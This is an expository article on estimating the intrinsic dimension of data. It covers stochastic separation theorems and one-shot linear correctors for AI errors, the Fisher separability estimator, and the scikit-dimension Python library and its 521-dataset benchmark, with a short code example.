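# Alexander Gorban and colleagues on intrinsic dimension estimation and the scikit-dimension library

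## Intrinsic dimension and why one-shot correction depends on it

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a dataset is the number of variables it effectively has. It is often far lower than the ambient dimension, the number of features recorded for each data point. Machine learning researchers estimate ID because it affects which methods will work on the data and how uncertain the predictions will be.

Alexander Gorban, Ivan Tyukin and their co-authors came to the subject by asking a practical question. When an AI system already in use makes a single error, can a simple linear rule on its internal features catch that error if it recurs, without flagging cases the system gets right? They proved that it can if the data have enough dimensions. With Evgeny Mirkes, Andrei Zinovyev, Jonathan Bac and others, they also worked on measuring how many dimensions a real dataset has.

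### What intrinsic dimension means

Suppose a point moves along a curve and an instrument records its position in 100 coordinates. The ambient dimension is 100, but the intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number, the distance travelled along the curve, determines all 100 coordinates. Recording more coordinates would raise the ambient dimension without changing the intrinsic dimension.

The term has no agreed mathematical definition beyond such clean cases, as Bac and Zinovyev (2020) point out in *Lizard Brain*, a review of methods for finding simple structure in complex data. There are two main ways to make it precise. The older one assumes that the data lie near a manifold (a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue) and defines the ID as the dimension of that manifold. The other, which needs no manifold, takes a measurable property of the cloud of points, such as how easily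 a flat cut separates one point from the rest, and compares it with the same property of a model distribution, such as points spread uniformly over a sphere in n dimensions. The n that gives the closest match is the effective dimension of the data.

*scikit-dimension* (Bac, Mirkes and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the software library of that name, uses "intrinsic dimension" for both the dimension of a manifold underlying the data and the effective dimension measured by how easily points can be separated. The two can differ. Albergante, Bac and Zinovyev (2019), in *Estimating the effective dimension of large biological datasets using Fisher separability analysis*, describe data with many small clusters that ordinary clustering misses. These clusters make points harder to separate and so lower the effective dimension, even when the data have no underlying low-dimensional manifold.

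### Cutting one point off from the rest

A point x is linearly separable from a set of other points if some hyperplane (the higher-dimensional version of a straight line across a page) has x on one side and all the others on the other. Standard algorithms can search for such a hyperplane, but the search becomes slow for large sets. For a support vector machine, a common choice, the computation grows roughly with the square or the cube of the number of points.

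Fisher separability, which takes its name from the statistician Ronald Fisher's linear discriminant of 1936, does away with the search. The direction of the cut comes from x itself. Once the data are centred and normalised, x is separated from y with parameter α, a number between 0 and 1, if

(x, y) < α(x, x).

Here (x, y) is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The inequality holds when y extends less than a fraction α as far in the direction of x as x itself does. If α = 0.8, for example, y must extend less than 80% as far.

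Every Fisher-separable point is linearly separable, but not every linearly separable point is Fisher-separable. Sidorov and Zolotykh (2020), in *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-Dimensional Spherical Layer*, found that random points become linearly separable at noticeably lower dimensions than they become Fisher-separable. Fisher's formula therefore requires a higher dimension, but it gives the separating hyperplane directly, without iterative training.

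### The one-shot corrector

Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, based their error corrector on this inequality. They wanted a corrector that is simple, learns without iteration, preserves the system's correct behaviour, and can fix new errors without undoing earlier fixes. Retraining the whole system is slow and can introduce new errors. The one-shot corrector instead sits outside the system and is built as follows.

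1. Collect the system's signals (inputs, internal features, outputs) as one vector per case, for many correct cases and for the error.
2. Subtract the mean of the cloud from every vector.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and drop the directions with very little variance. They would make the next step unstable.
4. Whiten the data: rescale them so that all remaining directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated.
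5. Call the error's vector x. For each new case z, compute (x, z) and flag the case if the result exceeds α(x, x).
6. Replace the output of a flagged case with a corrected one, and let every other output through.

After the preprocessing, learning the error requires storing only one vector and one threshold. The replacement output depends on the task. For a false alarm from a pedestrian detector, the corrector can cancel the detection. The original system is unchanged, so its operator can remove the corrector later, or treat the system and corrector together as a new system and add a second corrector.

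Lowering α makes the rule flag a wider region around x, which catches more near-repeats of the error but can also flag more correct cases. How many correct cases fall in that region depends on the dimension.

### The stochastic separation theorem

Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, considered M points drawn independently from one distribution in n dimensions. They proved that, with high probability, Fisher's formula separates every point from all the others if M is below a·exp(bn), where the positive constants a and b depend on the distribution and on the confidence required. This limit on M grows exponentially with the dimension. In their example, 2.7 million points drawn uniformly from a ball in 100 dimensions are all separable with probability above 99%.

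The 2017 proofs cover uniform distributions in a ball and distributions in a cube with independent coordinates, each with a variance that does not shrink towards zero. Later versions cover many more distributions. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) states the usual conditions in words: the distribution should have no heavy tails, so that extreme points are rare, and regions of small volume should not have large probability.

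The condition on small volumes follows from the geometry in the 2018 corrector paper. For a given correct case y, the positions of x that fail the test fill a ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the data to y/α. If all the data lie within a distance of 1 from the centre, this ball has a radius of at most 1/(2α), or 0.625 for α = 0.8. It then fills at most 0.625ⁿ of the volume within that distance in n dimensions, which is about 1% for n = 10 and less than one part in 10²⁰ for n = 100. In 100 dimensions, even with ten thousand correct cases, a random error is very unlikely to land in any of their balls unless the distribution concentrates in those small regions, as clustered real data may.

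In this version of the theorem, the correct cases can be anywhere in the ball, and only the error has to be random, with a density that is not too peaked. This is useful because the cases a working system handles are hardly ever independent draws from one fixed distribution.

### How fast the risk falls

For points spread uniformly over a sphere there is an explicit formula. Let p be the inseparability probability, the chance that a randomly drawn point is not Fisher-separated from a given one. For large n,

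p = (1−α²)^((n−1)/2) / (α√(2πn)).

Albergante and colleagues use this form. The original derivation has n−1 under the root, but they found that n works better in low dimensions, and the difference vanishes for large n.

On a sphere of radius 1, (x, x) equals 1, so the test fails exactly when the cosine of the angle between x and y exceeds α. For α = 0.8, this happens when the angle is below about 37 degrees. The points that fail form a round cap centred on x, with a rim of radius √(1−α²), which is 0.6. The sphere's surface has n−1 dimensions, so shrinking a patch of it to 0.6 of its linear size multiplies its area by 0.6 to the power n−1, which is the numerator of the formula. Each additional dimension multiplies the risk by about 0.6, while the denominator changes only slowly.

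With one error, 10,000 correct points and α = 0.8, the expected number of correct points on the wrong side of the cut is 10,000p. The corrector would wrongly change these points. The figures below are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Dimension n | Inseparability probability p | Correct points on the wrong side, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0016 | about 16 |
| 20 | 0.000007 | 0.07 |
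| 30 | 0.00000003 | 0.0003 |

In 10 dimensions, the corrector fixes one error and makes about 16 new ones. In 20 dimensions it will probably make no new errors, and in 30 it almost certainly makes none. In *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020) instead fixed the probability of success at 99% and calculated how many points a sample can contain if all of them must be separable from one given point. For α = 0.8, the limit is 5 points in 10 dimensions, 1,430 in 20 and 294,000 in 30. The limit is much lower if every point must be separable from every other. It is then 542 points in 30 dimensions and passes 100,000 only at about 50 dimensions.

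### Why thousands of features may not help

The n in these calculations is the intrinsic dimension. A neural network may produce 4,096 internal features for each image. But if those features effectively vary in only ten independent ways, the first row of the table applies, and the corrector will spoil about 16 correct cases in 10,000.

In their 2018 paper, Gorban and colleagues took 13,233 photographs of well-known people, which a face-recognition network had turned into vectors of 128 features. They kept 57 principal components, whitened the data and scaled every vector to length 1. For points spread uniformly on a sphere in 57 dimensions, the formula predicts practically no inseparable pairs at α = 0.8. But 3,826 photographs, or 29%, were inseparable from at least one other. The average inseparability matched that of a uniform sphere in about 16 dimensions. The FisherS estimator is based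 on the same idea of solving the formula for the dimension that matches the observed inseparability.

Much of that inseparability came from photographs of the same person, which the network was built to place close together. When only photographs of different people were compared, 37 remained inseparable and the effective dimension rose to about 27. This is partly good for a corrector, because a rule that also flags other photographs of the same person may be flagging the same error again. But it also means the relevant dimension depends on which points the rule has to separate.

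Tests on working systems are consistent with this. Gorban and colleagues report one in which a convolutional network detected pedestrians and the corrector used 4,096 features from one of the network's last layers. They picked 25 false alarms at random and varied the number of principal components they kept, which limits the dimension available to the rule. A single linear rule removed all 25 without any loss on the training set when they kept more than 87 components, but the separation was imperfect with 50 or fewer. On street video, one linear rule removed more than ten false alarms without losing true detections, but it gradually lost some as the experimenters used it to remove more.

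Keeping more components does not solve the problem, however. In a separate face detection test, keeping more than 200 could make results worse, because whitening amplifies directions that contain little except noise.

Correction does not always require high dimension. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2024) gives probability bounds for correctors that work through low-dimensional projections, and these bounds require neither high-dimensional data nor linear projections. One-shot correction, which takes little computing and fixes one error with one explicit hyperplane, does need high dimension. In *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples* (2025), correctors took far less computing than full retraining but generally did not reach the accuracy of a fully trained model. They also introduced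 some distortions, especially between emotions with similar features.

### The logarithm rule, the curse and the blessing

The expected number of spoiled cases is the number of correct points M times p, and p shrinks exponentially with n. To keep this product small, n has to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of M, plus a margin that depends on the confidence required. With α = 0.8, the multiple is about 2. By the sphere formula, keeping the expected number below 0.01 takes 24 dimensions for 10,000 correct points and only 33 for a million.

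Gorban and colleagues state the general rule as ID ≫ log M, meaning that the intrinsic dimension must be large compared with the logarithm of the number of points. They arrived at it by loosening an idea from the statistician David Donoho, who described a "post-classical" world of data in which features outnumber examples and classical statistics breaks down because it assumes the opposite. Gorban and colleagues argue that the characteristic effects of high dimension begin much earlier, once the dimension is large compared with log M. They also argue that this must be the intrinsic dimension, since data along a straight line remain one-dimensional however many features describe them.

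The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in 1957 for the difficulty of optimising over many variables. It now covers a family of problems that become exponentially harder as dimensions are added. Bac and colleagues stress that the curse depends on a dataset's ID, not its number of features, and they expect its effects under the same condition, ID ≫ ln M.

In high dimensions, random vectors of similar length are nearly at right angles to each other, which causes both the curse and the "blessing of dimensionality". By Pythagoras, the distance between any two of them is about √2 times their length. A point's nearest neighbour is then hardly nearer than its farthest one, so methods that classify a case by its neighbours become unreliable, which is the curse. The blessing is that (x, y) is close to zero while (x, x) is not, so the inequality (x, y) < α(x, x)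 holds by a wide margin and a single hyperplane can separate a single error from the other points. Sidorov and Zolotykh therefore call the condition ID ≫ log M neither a curse nor a blessing in itself, since it hurts a nearest-neighbour classifier but helps a one-shot corrector on the same data.

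## The Fisher separability estimator

In the face-photograph test, Gorban and colleagues compared one dataset's inseparability with the sphere formula. In 2019, Albergante and colleagues turned that comparison into a general procedure, now known as FisherS. They took the definitions and the formula from Gorban, Tyukin and their co-authors, who did not co-write the paper. Albergante and colleagues added an explicit solution for the dimension, a rule for choosing α, code in MATLAB and Python, and tests on synthetic and biological data.

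### The algorithm

The input is a table with one row for each of M data points and one column for each feature. FisherS goes through these steps:

1. Centre the data.
2. Apply principal component analysis and keep the components whose variance is at least a tenth of the largest.
3. Whiten the remaining components.
4. Divide each point's vector by its own length. Every point now lies on a sphere of radius 1.
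5. Compute the inner product of every pair of points.
6. For each point, count the others whose inner product with it exceeds α, and divide by M. The result is that point's inseparability probability.
7. Average these probabilities over all points to get the mean, p̄.
8. Find the n for which the sphere formula gives p̄.

The first three steps are the same preprocessing that the one-shot corrector uses. Step 4 is optional for a corrector but necessary for FisherS, because the reference distribution in FisherS is a sphere. The cutoff in step 2 is adjustable, and Albergante and colleagues recommend a tenth in most cases. Step 5 takes most of the computing time for large datasets, since 10,000 points form about 50 million pairs.

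Step 4 discards each point's distance from the centre, so FisherS cannot distinguish a solid ball from its surface. Bac and Zinovyev (2020), in *Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure*, sampled the 10-dimensional surface of an 11-dimensional ball, and FisherS estimated the surface's dimension as 11.

### Solving the formula for the dimension

The unknown n appears in the sphere formula both in an exponent and under a square root, so isolating it requires the Lambert W function rather than ordinary algebra. For a positive number v, W(v) is the number w that satisfies w·eʷ = v. For example, W(e) = 1, because 1·e¹ = e.

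Let c = −ln(1−α²). Squaring the sphere formula and rearranging it gives

cn·e^(cn) = c / (2π p̄² α² (1−α²)).

The left side has the form w·eʷ with w = cn, so

n = W( c / (2π p̄² α² (1−α²)) ) / c.

Suppose α = 0.8 and the measured p̄ is 0.00159, so an average point is inseparable from about 16 in every 10,000 others. Then c is 1.022, the argument of W is about 279,000, and W of that is 10.22. Dividing by c gives n = 10.

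The estimate is not very sensitive to errors in p̄, because p̄ falls exponentially as n grows. In this example, halving p̄ would raise n by only about 1.2.

### Choosing α

For points spread uniformly over a sphere, every α should give roughly the same n. FisherS therefore computes n at many values of α. scikit-dimension's *Source code for skdim.id._FisherS* (2020) sets the default range at 0.60 to 0.98, in steps of 0.02.

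Estimates are unreliable at both ends of the range of α. Bac and Zinovyev tested 2,000 points from balls of 2 to 10 dimensions and found that small values of α gave biased estimates. The sphere formula slightly overstates the true inseparability, so solving it for n gives a value that is too high. Large values of α leave few inseparable pairs, and in the same test, estimates at the largest usable α became unstable from seven dimensions upwards.

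To get a single number, Albergante and colleagues find the largest α at which at least one pair is still inseparable, and take the n at 0.8 times that value. The library uses 0.9 instead. This makes little difference for a uniform cloud but can matter a lot for an uneven one, so anyone comparing published FisherS values needs to know which rule produced them. For example, if tight clusters are added to a uniform sphere in 30 dimensions so that one pair in a thousand is inseparable at every α in the range, the formula gives an n of about 22 at α = 0.6, 12 at 0.78 and 8 at 0.88. The largest usable α is 0.98, so the paper's rule would give about 12 and the library's about 8.

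### The highest dimension a sample can register

In high dimensions, a sample can contain no inseparable pairs. Then p̄ is zero and the formula has no solution. The library skips any α where this happens, and if it happens at every α, it returns "not a number" instead of an estimate. The code includes a warning for this case, but a line near the top of the same file turns warnings off, so the user may see only "not a number".

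The highest finite estimate comes from a sample with exactly one inseparable pair. On a sphere, inseparability is mutual, so each point in the pair has an inseparability probability of 1/M, and the mean over all M points is 2/M². Putting this mean into the formula gives the following limits.

| Number of points M | Highest n at α = 0.6 | Highest n at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 22 |
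| 2,500 | 57 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 69 | 31 |
| 100,000 | 89 | 40 |

Bac and Zinovyev take 1/M² as the smallest possible mean, which raises the limit for 1,000 points at α = 0.6 to about 52. With either figure, the limit grows only with the logarithm of M, so collecting ten times as much data adds about 20 dimensions at α = 0.6. A missing value is still useful to someone building a corrector, because it means that, after preprocessing, every point in the sample is Fisher-separable from every other at every α tested.

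In their 2019 paper, Albergante and colleagues report an estimate of 68.74 for a 70-dimensional cube sampled with 2,500 points, which is above the limit of 57 in the table. They must have used a smaller α, since the formula can return 68.74 from 2,500 points only if α is below about 0.56. At α = 0.5 the limit rises to about 88, and a uniform sphere in 70 dimensions would give about 15 inseparable pairs. At α = 0.6 the expected number is only about 0.05, so a user who runs the library with its default settings on a sample like this will usually get no estimate.

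The maximum possible estimate is lower for an individual point than for a whole dataset. Bac and Zinovyev introduced two ways to estimate dimension at individual points, because it can vary from one part of a dataset to another. The first solves the formula with the point's own inseparability probability. The smallest non-zero value of that probability is 1/M, so with M = 1,000 points and α = 0.6 the estimate cannot exceed about 23. The second runs FisherS on the point's nearest neighbours. The scikit-dimension documentation for *skdim.id.FisherS* gives a default of 100 neighbours, for which the limit at α = 0.6 is about 30.

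They tried both methods on a row of ten balls, with dimensions from 2 to 11 and 500 points in each. Both methods' estimates rose with the dimension. The estimates from single probabilities varied more within each ball, while those from neighbourhoods were inaccurate where a neighbourhood included points from two balls. On images of handwritten digits, the local dimension was much lower for the digit 1 than for the others, perhaps because there are fewer ways to vary a single stroke.

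### The 2019 benchmark

Albergante and colleagues compared FisherS with seven other estimators on 16 synthetic manifolds. Each had 2,500 points, with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. They also used 698 images of a sculpted face. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but the images vary only in horizontal pose, vertical pose and the direction of the light.

The table below shows six of the 17 results for FisherS and three other estimators. DANCo uses both the distances and the angles between neighbouring points. ESS (Expected Simplex Skewness) compares the volumes of simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles, with the volumes they would have if their edges met at right angles. TwoNN uses the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

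| Dataset | Features | Components FisherS kept | True ID | FisherS | DANCo | ESS | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M13 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 4 | 3.16 | 5.50 |
| Face images | 4,096 | 28 | 3 | 3.12 | 4 | 7.49 | 3.49 |
| M4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 5.78 | 4 | 7.79 | 3.96 |
| M8 | 72 | 24 | 12 | 17.41 | 17 | 24.11 | 13.15 |
| M12 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19.83 | 20 | 19.90 | 16.94 |
| 70-dimensional cube | 71 | 70 | 70 | 68.74 | 71 | 71.95 | 39.18 |

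Only FisherS, DANCo and ESS gave estimates close to 70 for the 70-dimensional cube. The other five estimators gave between 30 and 43. On this dataset, FisherS took 1.9 seconds, DANCo 25.6 seconds and ESS half a second. The three programs were written in different languages, so the times can't be used to compare the methods alone.

The good results in high dimensions are less impressive than they look. On six of the eight synthetic sets with 10 or more dimensions, including the cube, FisherS came within 7% of the true value. But the number of components left after step 2 was already exactly right for those six, so the later steps had nothing to correct. M8 was harder because its 12-dimensional manifold extends through 24 principal components, and FisherS gave an estimate between 12 and 24. It overestimated M4 and M6 in the same way. The face images are better evidence for the method, since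 FisherS started from 28 components and estimated a dimension of 3.12.

The paper reports a mean error of 28.82% for FisherS, the lowest of the eight estimators, compared with 43.04% for DANCo and 74.91% for TwoNN. These means do not match the individual results printed above them, which average about 21% for FisherS, 29% for DANCo and 47% for TwoNN. FisherS still has the lowest error on the recalculated figures, followed by correlation dimension, a much older method, at 26%.

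However, FisherS's lead over DANCo depends on one dataset, M13. M13 is a curve, with a true dimension of 1, so DANCo's estimate of 4 counts as a 300% error. Without M13, DANCo's average error is about 13% and FisherS's about 18%, while the other six estimators are all above 20%. The benchmark supports ranking FisherS among the two most accurate methods tested, but not ranking it above DANCo.

### Fine-grained lumping in biological data

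Gorban and Tyukin coined the term "fine-grained lumping" for the small, hidden clusters that can lower the effective dimension of data with no underlying manifold. Albergante and colleagues look for these clusters in the profile of n over α and in the histogram of inseparability probabilities. In the example of the 30-dimensional sphere, the profile slopes downwards because clustered pairs remain inseparable at high α. The histogram for a uniform sphere has one narrow spike, since all its points are equally separable, whereas clusters spread the values out or add further peaks.

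Their main example is a table of mutations in 945 breast cancer tumours. They removed genes with fewer than five mutations across all the tumours, which left 2,932 genes. Each gene was one data point, with one feature per tumour recording whether that tumour had a damaging mutation in the gene. They divided each tumour's entries by its total number of mutations so that heavily mutated tumours would not dominate. Researchers usually regard such data as high-dimensional because two tumours rarely share many mutations.

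FisherS kept 34 components, but the genes were only about as separable as points on a uniform sphere in 7 dimensions. At α = 0.8, the sphere formula predicts that an average gene will be inseparable from about 26 others if n is 7, and from practically none if n is 34. Someone who used the number of principal components as the dimension would therefore badly underestimate the risk that a linear rule will select the wrong points.

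Genes varied widely around this average. Most were easy to separate, but a noticeable fraction remained inseparable from some others even at α = 0.88. When Albergante and colleagues plotted the data in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep close neighbours together, the less separable genes appeared as small clusters within a sparse cloud. This fits fine-grained lumping well, but it is weak evidence on its own because t-SNE can make clusters look more distinct than they are.

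They also analysed gene activity in 21,612 cells from a planarian, a flatworm that can regenerate its body. The data had 4,515 features. FisherS kept 7 components and estimated a dimension of about 4. The histogram had several peaks, and separability differed between cell types in ways that cell counts did not explain. Neurons were among the hardest cells to separate and epidermal cells among the easiest. For a dataset like this, a single global dimension poorly predicts how well a linear rule will work on a particular cell type.

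### Tests by other researchers

Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, tested six estimators on simulated brain recordings of known dimension. They drew six independent signals from the firing rates of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and mixed them at random into 96 channels. They made ten datasets this way and ten more in which they also passed each channel through a steep exponential function, which bent the flat six-dimensional data into a curved shape.

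All six methods, including FisherS, were accurate on the flat data. On the curved data, the three linear methods failed, with errors of more than 400% in the worst case. FisherS gave an estimate slightly below 6. TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator, which both use distances to neighbours, were more accurate.

Altan and colleagues then multiplied each channel by a random number between 1 and 10, since real channels vary widely in strength. Most of the estimates fell, but those of TwoNN and Levina–Bickel stayed accurate. Whitening would cancel this rescaling if FisherS kept every component, so rescaling can affect FisherS only by changing which components pass the cutoff in step 2.

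After this test they dropped FisherS and continued with TwoNN, Levina–Bickel and one linear method. Their later findings, that noise inflates the estimates and that no method is reliable above about 20 dimensions, are based on those three. The study is good evidence that neighbour-based methods do better than FisherS on clean, curved, low-dimensional data. But they did not test FisherS in high dimensions, where the 2019 benchmark had found that it outperformed those methods.

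Eser, Akbaş and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance*, checked how stable FisherS is before using it to train image classifiers. They drew points from normal distributions with equal variance in every direction. The estimates changed little as they varied the number of points and embedded them in spaces with more and more features. This was an easy test, because such points become uniform on a sphere once FisherS scales them to length 1, and the extra features add no variance in new directions.

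They also used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The estimate for each class stayed fairly stable when they used fewer photographs and when they added so much noise that the pictures were hardly recognisable. The cutoff in step 2 probably explains the resistance to noise. Noise spread evenly over thousands of pixel values adds only a little variance in each direction, so directions that contain mostly noise fall below the cutoff. But the cutoff would also remove real variation that was weak.

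Eser and colleagues then sampled each class during training according to its estimated dimension instead of its number of images. This raised accuracy by up to 2.1% with one sampling method. The sampling depends only on the relative sizes of the estimates, so the gain suggests that FisherS ranks the classes usefully but does not show that its values are correct.

FisherS uses angles rather than distances to nearest neighbours, a feature that *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) mentions when applying it. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) proved that their estimator, which uses neighbour distances, approaches the dimension of a smooth manifold as the sample grows, for any distribution of points whose density has an upper limit and a lower limit above zero. FisherS has no such guarantee,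 because clustering lowers its estimate even if the manifold stays the same.

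## The scikit-dimension library and its benchmark

FisherS, DANCo and TwoNN measure different properties of the same cloud of points, so anyone who wants to compare their estimates needs all of them in one place. By 2021, R and MATLAB users already had such collections, but Python users had only separate packages for a few methods. Bac and colleagues, including Gorban, Tyukin and Mirkes, built scikit-dimension to give Python users a single library. They then ran 19 estimation methods from the library on 521 datasets.

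The library has two modules. The `id` module contains the estimators, and the `datasets` module generates synthetic data for testing them. The interface follows that of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, so every estimator uses the same few commands.

### A minimal example

The code below places a 5-dimensional ball in 10-dimensional space and estimates its dimension in two ways. It is adapted from an example in Bac and colleagues' introduction to the library.

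```python
import numpy as np
import skdim

points = np.zeros((1000, 10))
points[:, :5] = skdim.datasets.hyperBall(1000, 5, random_state=0)

whole = skdim.id.FisherS().fit(points)
print(whole.dimension_)

local = skdim.id.lPCA().fit_pw(points, n_neighbors=100)
print(np.mean(local.dimension_pw_))
```

The ambient dimension is 10, but the last five coordinates are always zero, so both printed numbers should be close to 5. The `fit` command computes and stores one global estimate from all 1,000 points. The `fit_pw` command runs the estimator on each point's 100 nearest neighbours and stores 1,000 local estimates, which the last line averages. To switch methods, the user changes only the estimator's name and any settings specific to it.

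Local estimates suit data whose dimension varies. One of the library's test sets, for example, joins a line, a disk and a ball, with dimensions 1, 2 and 3, and a single global estimate would describe none of them well. The user has to choose the size of the neighbourhoods. They should be large compared with the noise and contain enough points, but small enough that the manifold inside each is nearly flat.

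### What the estimators measure

scikit-dimension's *API* lists twelve estimator classes. One of them, lPCA, offers seven different rules for reading a dimension from principal components, and another, MiND_ML, has two versions. With the other ten classes, that makes the 19 methods of the benchmark. They fall into four overlapping groups.

The seven lPCA rules estimate dimension from the variance along principal components. The Fukunaga–Olsen rule, for example, counts the components whose variance exceeds a set fraction of the largest variance, by default 5%. The Kaiser rule counts those with above-average variance. FisherS applies the same kind of cutoff as Fukunaga–Olsen before it measures separability.

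CorrInt and MADA estimate dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. CorrInt, the correlation dimension, counts the pairs of points that lie within a distance r of each other, then repeats the count for a larger r. If doubling r multiplies the number of pairs by 8, the dimension is 3, because 8 = 2³.

MLE, TwoNN, TLE, MOM and KNN use distances to nearest neighbours. MLE, the Levina–Bickel estimator, takes the distances r₁, r₂, … from each point to its k nearest neighbours and averages ln(rₖ/rⱼ) over the first k−1 of them. The estimate is 1 divided by this average, so an average of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10. In high dimensions most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so most neighbours are almost as far away as the k-th one. The logarithms are therefore small and the estimate is large.

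FisherS, DANCo, ESS and MiND_ML use concentration of measure, the tendency of distances and angles in high dimensions to cluster around typical values. In its simplest form, ESS averages the sines of the angles between pairs of points, as seen from the centre of a neighbourhood. For points spread uniformly in a ball, the average is 0.64 in 2 dimensions, 0.79 in 3 and 0.95 in 10, approaching 1 as the angles approach 90 degrees. ESS finds the dimension whose theoretical average matches the measured one.

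### The 521 datasets

Bac and colleagues took 499 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, choosing those with at least 1,000 rows, at least 10 features and no missing values. The largest had about 9.2 million rows, and the widest had 13,196 features. They added 18 datasets of gene activity in single cells and the four largest gene-activity datasets from The Cancer Genome Atlas.

They kept only numerical features, rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, and removed rows and columns that were nearly identical to others. They also cut each dataset to at most 100,000 rows. Four methods needed smaller samples:

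| Method | Largest table allowed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| KNN, MADA | 20,000 rows | Memory |
| DANCo | 10,000 rows, 100 features | Running time |
| ESS | 2,000 rows, 20 features | Running time |

When DANCo or ESS needed fewer features, Bac and colleagues replaced the original features with the leading principal components. As a result, ESS could not produce an estimate far above 20 for any dataset in the benchmark, even though it is one of the best methods for high dimensions.

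### Reliability and speed

Bac and colleagues first checked whether each method returned a positive, finite number. MADA and TLE failed most often. They then copied every feature in a few datasets and estimated the dimension again. The copies double the ambient dimension but add no information, so the estimate should stay the same.

The Kaiser rule fails this test because copying every feature doubles the variance along each existing component but leaves the average variance unchanged, since it also adds an equal number of components with no variance. Components that were just below the average now exceed it. The Fukunaga–Olsen rule is unaffected because the largest variance doubles along with the others.

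For the stability test, Bac and colleagues used three groups of similar datasets and assumed that the dimension should not vary much within each group. The datasets in one group described sets of chemicals using the same 1,024 features. The researchers also measured running times and found that, for every method, they could predict these well by multiplying a power of the number of rows by a power of the number of features.

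The table gives their ratings for ten of the methods, from −−− (worst) to +++ (best).

| Method | Valid output | Copied features | Similar datasets | Speed with many rows | Speed with many features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukunaga–Olsen | +++ | +++ | +++ | +++ | +++ |
| Kaiser | +++ | − | +++ | +++ | +++ |
| Largest gap between components | +++ | −−− | + | +++ | +++ |
| CorrInt | + | +++ | ++ | + | + |
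| KNN | ++ | −− | −− | − | ++ |
| TLE | −− | +++ | +++ | ++ | + |
| TwoNN | ++ | +++ | +++ | ++ | +++ |
| DANCo | + | +++ | +++ | −−− | −−− |
| ESS | +++ | +++ | +++ | −−− | −−− |
| FisherS | ++ | +++ | +++ | ++ | +++ |

FisherS does well on these tests, but none of them measures accuracy, since a method that returned a dimension of 7 for every dataset would get the top score in all five columns.

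### The consensus score

Applying 19 methods to 521 datasets should give 9,899 estimates, but about 250 (2.5%) were missing. Bac and colleagues filled the gaps with values predicted from the other methods. They assumed that most failures came from the code rather than the method and that a reasonable estimate always exists. That assumption is doubtful for FisherS, whose missing values can indicate high dimension. In that case, a prediction from methods that underestimate high dimensions will probably be too low.

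They then applied principal component analysis to the estimates, treating each dataset as a point with 19 coordinates, one per method. The first component explained 42.6% of the variation. All 19 methods contributed to it in the same direction and to a similar degree, so a dataset with a high estimate from one method tended to have high estimates from the others. If the methods had been unrelated, each component would have explained about 5%.

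The second component explained 21.3% of the variance and roughly separated the seven linear methods, which are based on principal components, from the nonlinear ones, except KNN. The other nonlinear methods formed two groups, each with similar results among its members: CorrInt, MADA, MOM, TwoNN, MLE and TLE in one, and FisherS, ESS, DANCo and MiND_ML in the other.

Since all the methods contributed similarly to the first component, Bac and colleagues combined their estimates into a consensus score. They converted each estimate to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that method's average over all 521 datasets. A dataset's consensus score is the mean of its 19 z-scores, so a positive score means that the dataset is higher-dimensional than average for the collection.

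The score correlated positively with the number of features (0.44) and negatively with the number of rows (−0.25). The number of features accounts for only about 19% of the variation in the score (0.44 squared). Datasets of similar size could have quite different scores, and most methods gave low estimates for some datasets with many features.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Most earlier benchmarks used artificial manifolds, whose intrinsic dimension is known. One exception that Bac and colleagues mention is *Fractional Norms and Quasinorms Do Not Help to Overcome the Curse of Dimensionality* (2020), by Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban. As part of a comparison of ways to measure distance, they applied several estimators to real datasets to judge how severely the curse of dimensionality affected the data. The 2021 benchmark extended this approach to far more datasets and methods.

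Researchers can use real datasets to check whether a method runs, how long it takes and whether its results resemble those of other methods, but not which estimate is right, because nobody knows the data's true dimension. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, go further and argue that a finite dataset has no dimension of its own. One can always draw a curve, however contorted, through all its points, so any dataset could count as one-dimensional. Only the underlying distribution has a dimension, and estimating it requires assumptions about how sharply that distribution can bend.

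Several methods can also agree on a wrong answer. When Binnie and colleagues drew 5,000 points from a 70-dimensional cube, the best estimates were 41.7 from TwoNN, 41.9 from MiND_ML and 43.2 from TLE. Someone who did not know the true dimension could easily take this agreement as confirmation that it was about 42.

The consensus score only ranks datasets within one collection. A score of 0.5 does not correspond to any particular number of dimensions and would change if the collection changed. The score also depends on which methods are included, and seven of the 19 are variants of principal component analysis. The builder of a one-shot corrector needs to know whether the dimension is nearer 10 or 20 to judge whether the corrector will work, and cannot learn this from the consensus score.

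### Releases and added estimators

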